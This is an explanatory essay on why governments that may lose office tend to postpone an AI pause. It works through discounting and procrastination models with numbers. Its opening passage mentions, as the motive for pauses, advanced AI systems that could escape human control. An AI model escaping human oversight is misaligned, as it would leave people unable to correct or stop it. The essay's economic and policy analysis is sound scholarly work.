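# Electoral turnover, short political horizons and the postponement of AI pauses

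## The question: who pays for an AI pause, and when

An AI pause is a government-imposed halt or slowdown in the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters think that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control, and that researchers need time to learn how to prevent this. A pause slows a country's growth, reduces investment and narrows its lead over rivals, and these losses begin at once. The benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is hard to see and may come years later, under a different government.

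Many policies have this timing, such as pension reform, trade liberalization and flood defences. Economists have built models in which a party that may lose office postpones such policies, even though its members and voters are patient. The party wants the policy carried out, but later. If these models fit AI, an incumbent (the party or leader now in office) might leave the pause to a successor (whoever holds office in a later term, possibly the same party).

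### What counts as a pause

An open letter made the idea of an AI pause widely known in 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the passage in a draft bill on data centres. Newer proposals tie the end of the pause to a condition instead of a date. Sanders's office announced one such bill in September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to the office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules.

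In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished a pause from a moratorium. Development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. "Pause" here refers to both, since both impose their costs from the first day.

The benefits of a pause depend on what laboratories do during it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In one kind of pause, all compute goes to customers. In another, capability research stops and its compute moves to safety research. Only the second could lastingly reduce danger, because the knowledge gained during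 the pause still helps make later, more capable models safer.

Several events that resemble a pause fall outside the definition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had delayed its next model by six weeks and asked Congress for rules, but the company chose that delay itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its most capable models for every user, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs recounts in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. That order took existing models out of use, which is different from stopping work on new ones. In July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means to slow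 AI development if necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

### Why the costs come first

Customers' losses from a pause come early. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Suppose a regulator makes the laboratory spend 12 months on safety research alone, then lets it follow the same full-speed development path while all its spare compute stays on safety. Customers get nothing until month 30. They lose the whole value of the first two years of AI services, but only 13 percent of the value of the first five years, because full-speed service resumes after month 30 and is by then worth far more. With 7.5 months of initial safety research instead, they lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

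A member of the US House of Representatives serves a two-year term. Over that period, the losses from either policy look very large, while over five years the losses from the less harmful one look almost negligible. Gan took the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are illustrations. The order of events is more reliable than the percentages, with losses coming while development is on hold and services recovering afterwards.

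Investors would react sooner than customers. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, shares in chipmakers fell on the next trading day, although no government had acted. *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (Reuters, 2026) cited a bank's forecast that five large technology companies would make capital investments of about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027. A pause would threaten much of that spending, but the damage would be uneven. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia, which sells the chips, fell more than 3 percent, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy them, rose. Some investors evidently thought the buyers could profit from spending less. One day of trading after public statements is weak evidence of what an actual pause would do, but it suggests that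 a government would hear complaints from particular firms within hours.

Governments talk most about the loss of strategic position, which also begins to grow in the first month. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint between a leader and a follower, the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This match adds little support for the estimate, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the targets used to fit the model's parameters. The leader would lose less ground if both countries paused, but a joint pause would have to be negotiated and verified.

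### Why the benefit comes late and is hard to see

The benefit of a pause is a lower probability of irreversibly losing control over AI. Gan expresses this danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that control is lost, given that it has not been lost yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of losing control within a year. In the scenario, the probability over the whole period is 75 percent at full speed. The policy with a year of safety research lowers it to 8 percent, even if safety research is only about two-thirds as productive as the scenario assumes.

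Those numbers are dramatic, but a government would still struggle to claim credit for them. On the same assumptions, the world has a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause, so a voter who has lived through a pause without a catastrophe cannot tell whether the pause prevented one.

The government also cannot be sure that a pause reduced the risk of catastrophe, because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. With the fitted value for that protection, a 12-month pause at the start that moves the freed compute to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. If safety research provided no protection, the same pause would cut it by less than 5 points, and a 12-month pause that began after about month 13 would raise it, because capable models would stay in use for longer without becoming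 any safer.

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as systems able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science, is 2038. Three US presidential elections fall between now and then. But he says he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. The sooner the danger comes, the more of a pause's benefit goes to the government that imposes it, and the less reason there is to expect postponement.

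The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to doubt the whole picture of early costs and late benefits. He counts the life-years of people alive today. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could raise remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to 1,400, so every year of delay is a year in which people go on dying of ordinary causes, some 170,000 a day. In that calculation the great prize is distant and the risk of dying in a failed launch is near. An annual discount rate of 3 percent therefore favours waiting *longer*. (The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch is also much better than life now, since impatience then counts against putting off the improvement.)

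Impatience does not always work against a pause, because its effect depends on which gains and losses the decision-maker counts. Bostrom's patient counts centuries of life, while a party facing an election has stronger reasons to count services, investment and share prices over the next few years, and on those measures the losses from a pause come first. The political models address this second case, which rests on an assumption about what politicians care about.

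### Discounting, and a plan that reverses

A *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight a person or party puts on a benefit one term from now, relative to the same benefit today. If δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 counts as 9 if it comes next term and as 8.1 if it comes in two terms. Each further term reduces its value by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way can be very impatient but will not change a plan merely because time has passed.

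*Present bias* is extra weight on the current period, beyond what a constant discount factor gives. Its simplest form is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which economists associate with David Laibson. Today's costs and benefits count in full, and those t terms away are multiplied by βδ^t, where δ is the constant discount factor and β is below one. *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) applies the formula to a policy-maker tempted to break a promise of low inflation. Because the penalty for breaking the promise comes later, β reduces its weight and makes cheating more likely.

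Suppose a pause costs 6 in the term when it happens and brings a benefit of 10 one term later. Let δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

- Pausing now is worth −6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = −1.5, so the government refuses.
- Pausing next term, judged from today, is worth 0.5 × (−0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 10) = +1.35, so the government is in favour.

A term later, the pause is due, so its cost counts in full again and the first calculation applies, giving −1.5. The government now refuses the pause it had planned, even though it has learned nothing new and its tastes have not changed. This is *time inconsistency*: wanting a policy carried out later, then not wanting it when the time comes.

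### Three kinds of short-termism

Journalists and politicians use "short-termism" for at least three different things, and the models predict different behaviour from each.

A *myopic* government, in the strict sense, has a low but constant discount factor. With δ = 0.45 and no present bias, pausing now is worth −6 + 0.45 × 10 = −1.5, as before, and pausing next term is worth 0.45 × −1.5, or about −0.7. The government prefers a later pause to an immediate one, but prefers no pause to either. *A Theory of Government Procrastination* (Furusawa and Lai, 2013) makes the general point that a merely myopic government either carries out the whole policy immediately or puts it off for good, and never wishes that a later government would act.

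Furusawa and Lai study a *turnover-driven* government. In their model, the two parties and the citizens all share one constant discount factor, so nobody is impatient in the ordinary sense. The government's present bias comes from the chance of losing office, combined with the lower value a party puts on public benefits that arrive while its rival governs. Like the government with β = 0.5, it refuses to pause now but would welcome a pause by a future government of either party.

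A *voter-following* government has no time preference of its own and does what impatient voters reward. The classic version is William Nordhaus's 1975 model, which *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025) summarizes. In that model, a government times inflation and unemployment around elections because voters judge it on what they remember, and their memory of bad years fades. In the case of a pause, if voters have a constant discount factor of 0.45 and the government adopts it, the government's numbers are the same as the myopic government's.

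| Government | Value of pausing now | Value, judged today, of pausing next term | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and sure of office (δ = 0.9) | +3.0 | +2.7 | A pause now |
| Myopic (δ = 0.45) | −1.5 | −0.7 | No pause |
| Turnover-driven (δ = 0.9, β = 0.5) | −1.5 | +1.35 | A pause, but later |
| Voter-following (voters' δ = 0.45) | −1.5 | −0.7 | No pause |

Three of these governments refuse to pause today, all by the same margin. Only the turnover-driven government wants a pause later. It would have a reason to sign a law scheduling a pause for the next term, and then to repeal it when the date came. The myopic and voter-following governments would not sign such a law.

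The separation is probably less clear in practice than in theory. It assumes that voters discount at a constant rate. If voters are present-biased, a government that follows their preferences will reverse its plans when they do. A party may also privately favour a pause but hold back because it fears the voters, in which case it would be happy for someone else to take the blame. Furusawa and Lai exclude such cases by assuming that parties and citizens have the same time preferences.

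### The question

In these models, present bias alone does not determine whether governments will repeatedly leave the pause to their successors. An incumbent may want its successor to act, but the successor will make the same calculation, treating its own term as the present. It might also refuse, act because it expects that nobody else will, or carry out only part of the policy. Furusawa and Lai find that procrastination need not last forever.

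Plain opposition to a pause can also look like postponement. In September 2026, President Trump called the safety threats from AI "a hoax", Reuters reported. A government that believes this sees no benefit in a pause at any date, so it is not postponing one.

The theory comes first, worked through with numbers, because it determines what we should expect to see. The evidence follows, drawn from statistical studies of governments likely to lose office, from election returns and voter surveys, and from the record of AI policy between 2023 and 2026.

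## How the chance of losing office produces present bias

A governing party is in office now but cannot be sure of holding office in any later term. Furusawa and Lai use this difference to derive the present bias of a government that faces turnover.

### From election odds to discount factors

In the two-party model, each period lasts one term and everyone has the same discount factor, δ. A party values a public benefit in full if it arrives while the party governs, but at only a fraction α, the *out-of-office weight*, if it arrives while the rival governs. With α = 0.5, a benefit worth 10 to a party in office is worth 5 to it in opposition. The same fraction applies to costs, so a party minds a costly policy less when its rival carries it out.

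Let p_k be the probability that today's incumbent party will govern k terms from now. The incumbent gives a benefit k terms away the weight

δ^k [p_k + (1 − p_k)α].

The bracket is a probability-weighted average of 1, which applies if the party governs in that term, and α, which applies if it does not. For the current term, p_0 is 1, so the weight is 1. For later terms, the bracket is below 1 unless α is 1 or the party is certain to govern.

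The probability p_k depends on how often incumbents win. Let φ_A be the chance that party A wins the next election when it is in office, and φ_B the same for party B. Party A can govern in term k + 1 in two ways: it governed in term k and won, or B governed in term k and lost. This gives

p_(k+1) = φ_A p_k + (1 − φ_B)(1 − p_k).

Starting from p_0 = 1, the solution is

p_k = L + (1 − L)(φ_A + φ_B − 1)^k, where L = (1 − φ_B)/(2 − φ_A − φ_B).

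L is the share of terms that party A holds in the long run. The incumbent advantage, φ_A + φ_B − 1, is the gap between A's chance of winning from office, φ_A, and its chance of winning from opposition, 1 − φ_B. Being in office today makes a party more likely to hold office in later terms, but this effect shrinks each term to φ_A + φ_B − 1 times its previous size.

Suppose each party has a 0.7 chance of re-election, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Then L is 0.5 and the incumbent advantage is 0.4.

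| Terms from now | Chance of holding office | Bracket | Full weight | Discount factor from the term before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.640 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.558 | 0.873 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.496 | 0.889 |

The party discounts the next term, relative to this one, much more heavily than the citizens do. Its discounting between terms 3 and 4 is almost exactly the same as theirs, because its chance of holding office hardly changes between those terms.

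A party with these weights makes plans that later governments will not carry out. Suppose a policy would bring a loss of 0.8 in term 3 and a benefit of 1 in term 4. Today's incumbent approves of it because, measured in term 3 values, it weighs the benefit at 0.889, which is more than the loss. When term 3 comes, whichever party governs will weigh the same benefit at only 0.765 and reject the policy.

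For the pause that costs 6 and brings a benefit of 10 one term later, this party values pausing now at −6 + 0.765 × 10 = +1.65 and pausing next term at −0.765 × 6 + 0.640 × 10 = +1.81. A party sure of staying in office would pause now. The party that faces elections would do so if the only alternative were never pausing, but it would prefer the pause to happen next term, when there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will be in office and bear the cost. Whether it waits depends on what it expects the next government to do.

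The risk of losing office does not always produce present bias. If a party can never return once it loses, and cares nothing about what happens afterwards (α = 0), its discount factor is constant. With a 0.7 chance of re-election, that factor is 0.63, so its weights on later terms are 0.63, 0.63², 0.63³ and so on. The party is myopic, but it never reverses a plan. Present bias appears if the party might come back, or if it still cares somewhat about the country under its rival.

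### When the match with quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exact

If incumbents have no electoral advantage, φ_A + φ_B equals 1 and the party has the same chance p of governing in every later term. The bracket is then a constant, which we can call β:

β = p + (1 − p)α = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − α).

The weights become 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, which is the quasi-hyperbolic formula. With even odds and α = 0.5, β is 0.75. The one-term discount factor is 0.675 for the first step and 0.9 for each later step.

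| | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bias vanishes in the last row, because a party with α = 1 does not care who governs when the benefit arrives. It also vanishes in the last column, because a party with p = 1 is certain to govern. When α is 0.9, even a party with a one in four chance of governing behaves almost like the citizens.

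A government with β = 0.5 would refuse the pause outright, but this value rests on a strong assumption. At even odds it requires α = 0, meaning that the party places no value on anything that happens while its rival governs. With β = 0.75, pausing now is worth −6 + 6.75 = +0.75 and pausing next term is worth about +2.0. A moderate bias is therefore enough to make a government prefer delay, but a government with this bias would refuse outright only if the pause cost more than 6.75. For the citizens, the pause is worthwhile at any cost below 9.

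β can also differ between the two parties. If party A wins 70 percent of elections whoever is in office, and α is 0.5, then β is 0.85 for A and 0.65 for B. An individual leader in a final permitted term has no chance of returning, so p is 0 and β equals α. How such a leader treats the future depends entirely on how much he or she cares about what happens after leaving office.

### Debt, default and growth

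Economists first used this result to explain why governments borrow and repay. In *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, Amador (2004) argues that countries repay their loans because governments facing turnover cannot save, so politicians expect to need loans again. A country that can save abroad should at some point find it profitable to default and live off its savings, and lenders who foresee this should never lend to it. Turnover prevents saving because an incumbent with a low chance of staying in power has a high short-term discount rate, and knows that whoever governs later will be just as impatient and will spend whatever the incumbent saves. Amador shows that this problem is equivalent to that of a hyperbolic consumer, a person who keeps planning to save next month.

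*Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) applies the same preferences to economic growth. Its model allows any number of parties, and each party gets more utility from a given level of consumption while it is in power. The match with quasi-hyperbolic discounting is again exact when incumbents have no advantage. The bias is stronger when there are more parties. With α = 0.5, β falls from 0.75 for two equally strong parties to 0.63 for four.

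In this model, foreigners are reluctant to invest in a heavily indebted country because its government is more tempted to default and seize what they have built. The government has to spend less now to pay down debt before investment can grow, and present-biased governments do this slowly. But if citizens discount at the world interest rate, the country eventually reaches the efficient amount of capital for any finite bias. Each incumbent wants to spend in its own term but weighs distant terms against each other just as citizens do, so it will support a path that leads to that amount. In the standard growth model, a government with a low constant discount factor would instead settle permanently for less capital.

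This result offers hope that postponed policies eventually happen, but it depends on a severe threat. Aguiar and Amador study the best outcome for citizens that governments will stick to when any default or seizure cuts the country off from foreign finance forever. A government that postpones an AI pause does not face that threat from lenders.

Aguiar and Amador also find that a larger incumbent advantage slows growth if each party's long-run share of terms stays the same, even though safer incumbents are more patient at first. In the worked case, the first discount factor was 0.765 with a 0.7 chance of re-election, against 0.675 with even odds. But the advantage spreads the loss of weight over several terms instead of confining it to the first, and a party that loses office may wait a long time to return. Counting changes of government can therefore be misleading. They note that Asia and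 Latin America change governments about equally often, but that Latin America is much more likely to have coups and other major changes, which suggests to them that being in office matters more there.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2017), in *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk*, try to quantify the effect. Standard models of default can reproduce the debts and interest rates of emerging economies only if governments are extremely impatient. The model requires an annual discount rate of 17.4 percent for Mexico, 11.5 percent for Peru and 20.2 percent for Turkey. Chatterjee and Eyigungor then add elections that the incumbent wins half the time, and a private benefit that leaders draw from public spending only while in office. With these additions, a rate of 5.1 percent is enough for all three countries.

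So turnover could account for the apparent impatience, but the exercise does not establish that it does. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, so figures on debt and interest rates cannot distinguish an impatient government from a patient one that might lose the next election.

Somewhat better evidence comes from a version of the model in which voters are more likely to re-elect a leader when the economy grows well. This leader is nearly certain to win in good times and discounts the future as citizens do. In bad times, the chance of re-election falls towards 50%, and the leader becomes more impatient, borrows more and pays a higher interest premium. For Mexico, this change raises the standard deviation of the premium in the model from 0.66 to 1.70 percentage points, much closer to the actual 2.50. The fit for Turkey also improves, but the model's figure for Peru is too high,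 at 3.20 against an actual 1.96.

In the same model, default hurts at once, since the country loses revenue and access to credit, while the relief from debt payments comes later. A leader who expects to lose the next election therefore has less reason to default than a secure one. Chatterjee and Eyigungor suggest this could explain why unpopular governments often delay a default and why a change of leader often triggers one.

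### Turnover and polarization together

Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, carry the idea over to environmental policy. A government can cut emissions now to reduce pollution later, but doing so leaves less money in its budget. Their formula is

β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b.

Here b measures how much the governing party gains from keeping emissions near the level it would choose if pollution did no harm. Δ is how much more a unit of remaining budget is worth to the party in power than to the party out of power. Harstad and Kessler interpret Δ as polarization, because the governing party spends the money on its own priorities, but they say it could also represent corruption.

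When b = 10, Δ = 4 and the odds of governing are even (p = 0.5), β is 0.8. If turnover becomes more frequent and p falls to 0.25, β falls to 0.7. If p stays at 0.5 but polarization doubles Δ to 8, β falls to 0.6. If both happen, β falls to 0.4. This combined fall of 0.4 from the starting value is larger than the sum of the separate falls, 0.1 and 0.2, because losing office matters more when the parties disagree more about what to do with it.

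The formula has the same form as Furusawa and Lai's, with Δ/b in place of 1 − α. In their model, every public cost and benefit loses weight when a rival governs, whereas in Harstad and Kessler's only money does, and pollution counts in full whoever governs.

In the model, an incumbent cuts emissions during its own term by exactly as much as a party certain to stay in power would. Turnover changes only how much the incumbent wants later governments to cut, which is 1/β times as much as they will. With β = 0.8, it wants them to cut 25 percent more than they will.

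Under this accounting, the pause's benefit of 10 counts in full whichever party is in office, but its cost of 6 is multiplied by β if it falls in a later term. With β = 0.8, pausing now is worth −6 + 9 = +3.0, the same as for a party sure of office. Pausing next term is worth −0.9 × 0.8 × 6 + 8.1, or about +3.8. A party can therefore care about a danger equally whichever party is in office and still prefer to have the pause later.

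A government may abandon its plans for reasons unrelated to turnover. Harstad and Kessler point out that politicians may be present-biased as individuals, as many people are. Even a benevolent government can become time-inconsistent when its citizens have different discount factors. The turnover explanation would be better supported if the bias grew when an incumbent's prospects worsened or when the parties moved further apart.

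### Why a party might care less about what happens under its rival

The derivation needs α to be below one, and economists have offered several reasons why it might be. Furusawa and Lai argue that public benefits help a governing party achieve its other goals. Good infrastructure makes its industrial and social policies work better, and contented citizens give it political capital, which the burdens of a policy use up. An opposition party gets none of this help. The argument is reasonable but fits poorly with their basic model. Political capital is valuable largely because it wins elections, but the basic model fixes the chances of re-election regardless of what a party does, so credit from voters can help a party there only by making it easier to govern.

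A second reason is that the governing party controls the budget. Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2015) derive α from this in *Continuous Markov Equilibria with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*. In their model, two groups of equal size each have a party, and the party in power divides public money between the groups. Each party values spending on the other group at some fraction of spending on its own. If that fraction is 0.2 and utility rises with the square root of spending, the governing party gives the other group only 4 percent as much as its own. α is then 0.38, and with even odds β is 0.69. If the fraction is 0.5, α is 0.8 and β is 0.9. If each party values spending on both groups equally, there is no bias.

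Disagreement alone is not enough to produce present bias, however. When the rival governs, a party's own supporters receive little, so extra money is worth more to them. If utility is logarithmic, this exactly cancels the effect of disagreement, and α is one however polarized the parties are. If the value of extra money falls off faster still, α is above one, and the party would prefer the money to arrive while its rival governs. Aguiar and Amador need a similar condition when they interpret the benefit of office as a larger share of public spending, obtained through corruption or pork-barrel projects. The budget argument therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly the value of extra spending diminishes.

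Aguiar and Amador also allow that the reason may be more psychological, with the responsibilities or temptations of power changing how a party weighs the present against the future. Parties in their model understand this and know that their views will change again in opposition.

The private benefits in Chatterjee and Eyigungor's default model give some idea of how low α might have to be. Their fitted out-of-office weights are 0.16 for Mexico, 0.66 for Peru and 0.23 for Turkey. With even odds and no incumbent advantage, those weights would make β about 0.58, 0.83 and 0.62. But Chatterjee and Eyigungor chose the weights to make the model match the interest premium on each country's debt. The weights therefore show how strongly leaders would have to prefer spending in office for the theory to work, and are not independent measurements of that preference.

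All these reasons are more convincing for public money than for public safety. One of Furusawa and Lai's examples is the flood defences of New Orleans, which governments left inadequate for years before Hurricane Katrina breached them in 2005. A party may well get more out of a construction budget when it controls the money, but it is harder to see why it would mind a flooded city much less because the other party was in office.

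An AI pause involves both kinds of value. The lost growth and revenue resemble the construction budget, so a party could plausibly care about them much more while it governs. The reduced risk of catastrophe resembles the flood defences, and α for it may be close to one, especially if the catastrophe is extinction. By Harstad and Kessler's accounting, an incumbent with both concerns would still prefer the pause to begin in a later term.

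## A model in which each government leaves a costly policy to the next

An incumbent that wants a costly policy to begin next term has to consider what the next government will do. Whether that government is the rival party or the same party re-elected, the cost will fall in its term. Furusawa and Lai's theory of government procrastination (2011, revised 2013) models what happens when every government reasons this way.

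### The game

In each term, one of two parties wins office at random. A policy costs c, once, in the term when a government carries it out, and yields a benefit of 1 in that term and every later one. Citizens with a discount factor of δ value these benefits at 1/(1 − δ) in total. If δ = 0.9, the total is 10, so the policy is worth having if c is below 10. Each term the government either acts or waits, and the game ends once a government has acted. In the first version of the model, the policy is all or nothing, like building a bridge.

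A person who keeps putting off a task is playing a game against her future selves. A government is playing against both its own future selves and its rival's, and it cannot bind any of them. Furusawa and Lai note that this difference nearly disappears when the parties are evenly matched. The rival will face the same choice the incumbent would have faced, so the game can be read as one between a party and its own future selves.

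Take a party with even odds in every election (p = 0.5) that places no value on anything that happens while its rival governs (α = 0). It weighs next term's costs and benefits at 0.45, those of the term after at 0.405, and so on. All the benefits after the current term add up to 4.5 for this party, half of what they are worth to citizens. Its choices are then worth:

- acting now: 1 − c + 4.5 = 5.5 − c
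- having whoever governs next term act: 4.5 − 0.45c

If the party waits one term, it gives up this term's benefit of 1 and saves 0.55 of the cost, c. Waiting is therefore better than acting now if c is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Acting now is worse than never having the policy if c is above 5.5.

These two thresholds divide policies into three ranges. If c is at most 1.8, both parties act as soon as they are in office, despite their present bias. If c is above 5.5, neither ever acts, even though citizens would gain from the policy at any cost up to 10. Between 1.8 and 5.5, a party acts if it expects its rival never to act, but prefers to wait if it expects its rival to act.

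### The middle range: waiting for the other party

In the middle range the parties are in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to bear the cost of a policy that benefits both. Furusawa and Lai find three stationary equilibria, in which each party follows the same rule whenever it is in office and the policy is still undone, and neither could do better by changing its rule.

In two of them, one party always acts and the other always waits. Suppose c = 4. Acting is worth 1.5 to the party in office. If that party knows its rival will act on taking office, waiting is worth about 3.7, so it waits. The rival knows that nobody else will ever act, so it acts and gets 1.5 rather than nothing. The delay is short, because if the waiting party governs today, the other takes over after two terms on average.

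In the third equilibrium, the mixed one, each government acts with a certain probability. Governments do not choose at random, so the probability is better understood as the rival's uncertainty about what the government will do. It has to be just high enough to make waiting as attractive as acting. Acting now is worth 1.5 to the party in office. Waiting a term discounts payoffs by a tenth, so the party's prospects next term must be worth about 1.67 to match that. The extra 0.17 comes from the chance that the rival wins and acts, which would leave the party with 4.5 instead of 1.5. If the rival has an even chance of winning, it must act with a probability of about 0.11. The policy is delayed by eight terms on average, or 32 years if terms last four years.

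| Cost c | Value to the incumbent of acting now | Chance that a government acts | Average delay in terms | Share of the citizens' gain lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 21% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 8 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 35 | 78% |

Delay grows very quickly as the cost nears the top of the range. At a cost of 5, the policy's benefit to citizens would equal its cost, and the incumbent would gain slightly from acting alone. Yet the parties delay the policy for 35 terms on average, because a party with so little to gain from acting will wait if there is even a small chance that its rival will act.

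### A plan that reverses every term

At c = 6, acting now is worth 5.5 − 6 = −0.5 to the incumbent, so it refuses. If the next government acts instead, the policy is worth 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8 to the incumbent. If action comes in two terms, it is worth 1.62, and each further term of delay reduces this value by another 10%. The incumbent therefore most prefers that the next government act, whichever party is in power.

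When the next term comes, acting is worth −0.5 to the government in office, and leaving the policy to its successor is worth +1.8. It refuses too, as does the government after it, though all of them can sincerely say that the policy ought to happen soon. Each refuses because it would lose by acting, even if this were the policy's last chance. The refusal does not depend on hopes of shifting the cost to the other party, since at c = 6 no government expects any later one to act.

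A myopic government with a constant discount factor of about 0.82 would also value acting now at −0.5, but it would not want its successor to act either. Two parties with this discount factor would immediately carry out any policy costing less than 5.5, without the delays shown in the table.

Harstad and Kessler study how a government facing turnover can use environmental treaties to bind its successors. They find that more countries sign than would if governments were time-consistent, especially where politics is unstable and polarized. In Furusawa and Lai's game, governments have no such way to bind their successors, and an all-or-nothing policy that costs 6 is never adopted.

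### Doing it piece by piece

Many policies are divisible. A government can cut some tariffs, or close part of a budget deficit, and get part of the benefit. Furusawa and Lai show that this makes two further outcomes possible.

In the middle range, one equilibrium mirrors the mixed equilibrium. Each government carries out a fixed fraction of what remains, equal to the probability that it would have acted on an indivisible policy. At c = 4 that fraction is one ninth per term, so half the policy is in place after about six terms and a third is still missing after nine. Furusawa and Lai suggest that this fits the history of trade. The United States, Europe and Japan, which had large industries exposed to imports, liberalized gradually, while Singapore and Hong Kong, which had small ones, moved most of the way to free trade. They offer this as anecdotal evidence, and many other differences between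 the two groups could explain it.

The other can sustain policies that cost more than 5.5. It relies on a trigger strategy in which each government does its share as long as every earlier government has done so, and after a single lapse no later government acts. Suppose c = 8 and each government is supposed to carry out a tenth of what remains. Its own share is worth 0.1 × (5.5 − 8) = −0.25 to it. The shares that later governments will carry out are worth +0.43 to it, because most of their cost falls in terms that it discounts heavily. The current government therefore does its share, which is worth +0.18 overall, because skipping it is worth nothing.

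With these numbers, some pace of reform works for any cost below about 9.2, which is close to the 10 at which the policy stops being worth having. Costlier policies require a slower pace. A government can carry out up to 78 percent of the remainder each term when c = 6, but only about 21 percent when c = 8 and 3 percent when c = 9. The process can also never finish, because the government that completed the policy would bear a loss and get nothing later in return. For the same reason, the arrangement cannot work for a bridge, because the first government to act would build all of it.

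This outcome is fragile. The threat to stop forever works if everybody believes it, but after a lapse both parties would gain by forgiving it and starting again, so a government that expects forgiveness has a reason to skip its turn. The parties must also agree on what counts as a tenth of the policy. Even if they do, it remains an equilibrium for no government to do anything.

### Dominant parties and one-party states

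If one party wins more often than the other, it expects to be in office for more of the benefits, so it is willing to bear a larger cost. The party that wins less often becomes less willing to bear the cost. Furusawa and Lai derive the thresholds for parties with no incumbent advantage and α = 0. With δ = 0.9, these thresholds give the following ranges of c.

| Larger party's chance of winning each election | Both parties act at once | Larger party acts, smaller party waits | Several outcomes possible | Nobody acts |
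|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up to 1.8 | none | 1.8 to 5.5 | above 5.5 |
| 0.7 | up to 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.7 and 3.7 to 7.3 | 2.7 to 3.7 | above 7.3 |
| 0.9 | up to 1.1 | 1.1 to 9.1 | none | above 9.1 |

If a policy costs 7, evenly matched parties never carry it out. Once the larger party's chance of winning reaches two-thirds, that party acts whenever it is in office, so the chance of action in each term jumps from zero to two-thirds and then rises with the party's chance of winning.

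For a low-cost policy, the effect can go the other way. At c = 1.5, evenly matched parties both act immediately. But a party with only a 0.3 chance of governing values acting now at 2.2 and leaving the policy to the next term at 2.3, because its stronger rival will probably be in office and bear the cost. It therefore waits, and the policy is adopted only when the larger party wins. The chance of action falls from 1 to about 0.63 as soon as the smaller party stops acting, and recovers only as the larger party becomes more likely to govern.

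The 2011 paper predicted that governments with a more dominant party tend to procrastinate less, and the 2013 revision limits this to costly policies. Even the narrower prediction fails in some equilibria of the middle range. In one, the larger party waits, so greater dominance means longer delay. Furusawa and Lai find that in the mixed equilibrium dominance does not affect the chance of action, because the smaller party acts more often as the larger one acts less.

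The paper's main example is China, which had 649 kilometres of high-speed railway in 2008 and nearly 8,400 a few years later. Its rural health insurance covered 3 percent of eligible people in 2003 and 97.5 percent by 2012, according to official statistics. These two successes were picked because they fit the model, and a fair test would also include the costly reforms that China's government put off. In the model, a party certain to govern forever never delays a worthwhile policy. A real one-party state may fall far short of this, since its individual leaders can still lose their positions to colleagues.

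### When voters reward the party that acts

So far, the chance of winning has not depended on what a government does. In an extension, Furusawa and Lai assume that carrying out the policy raises a party's chance of re-election in every later term.

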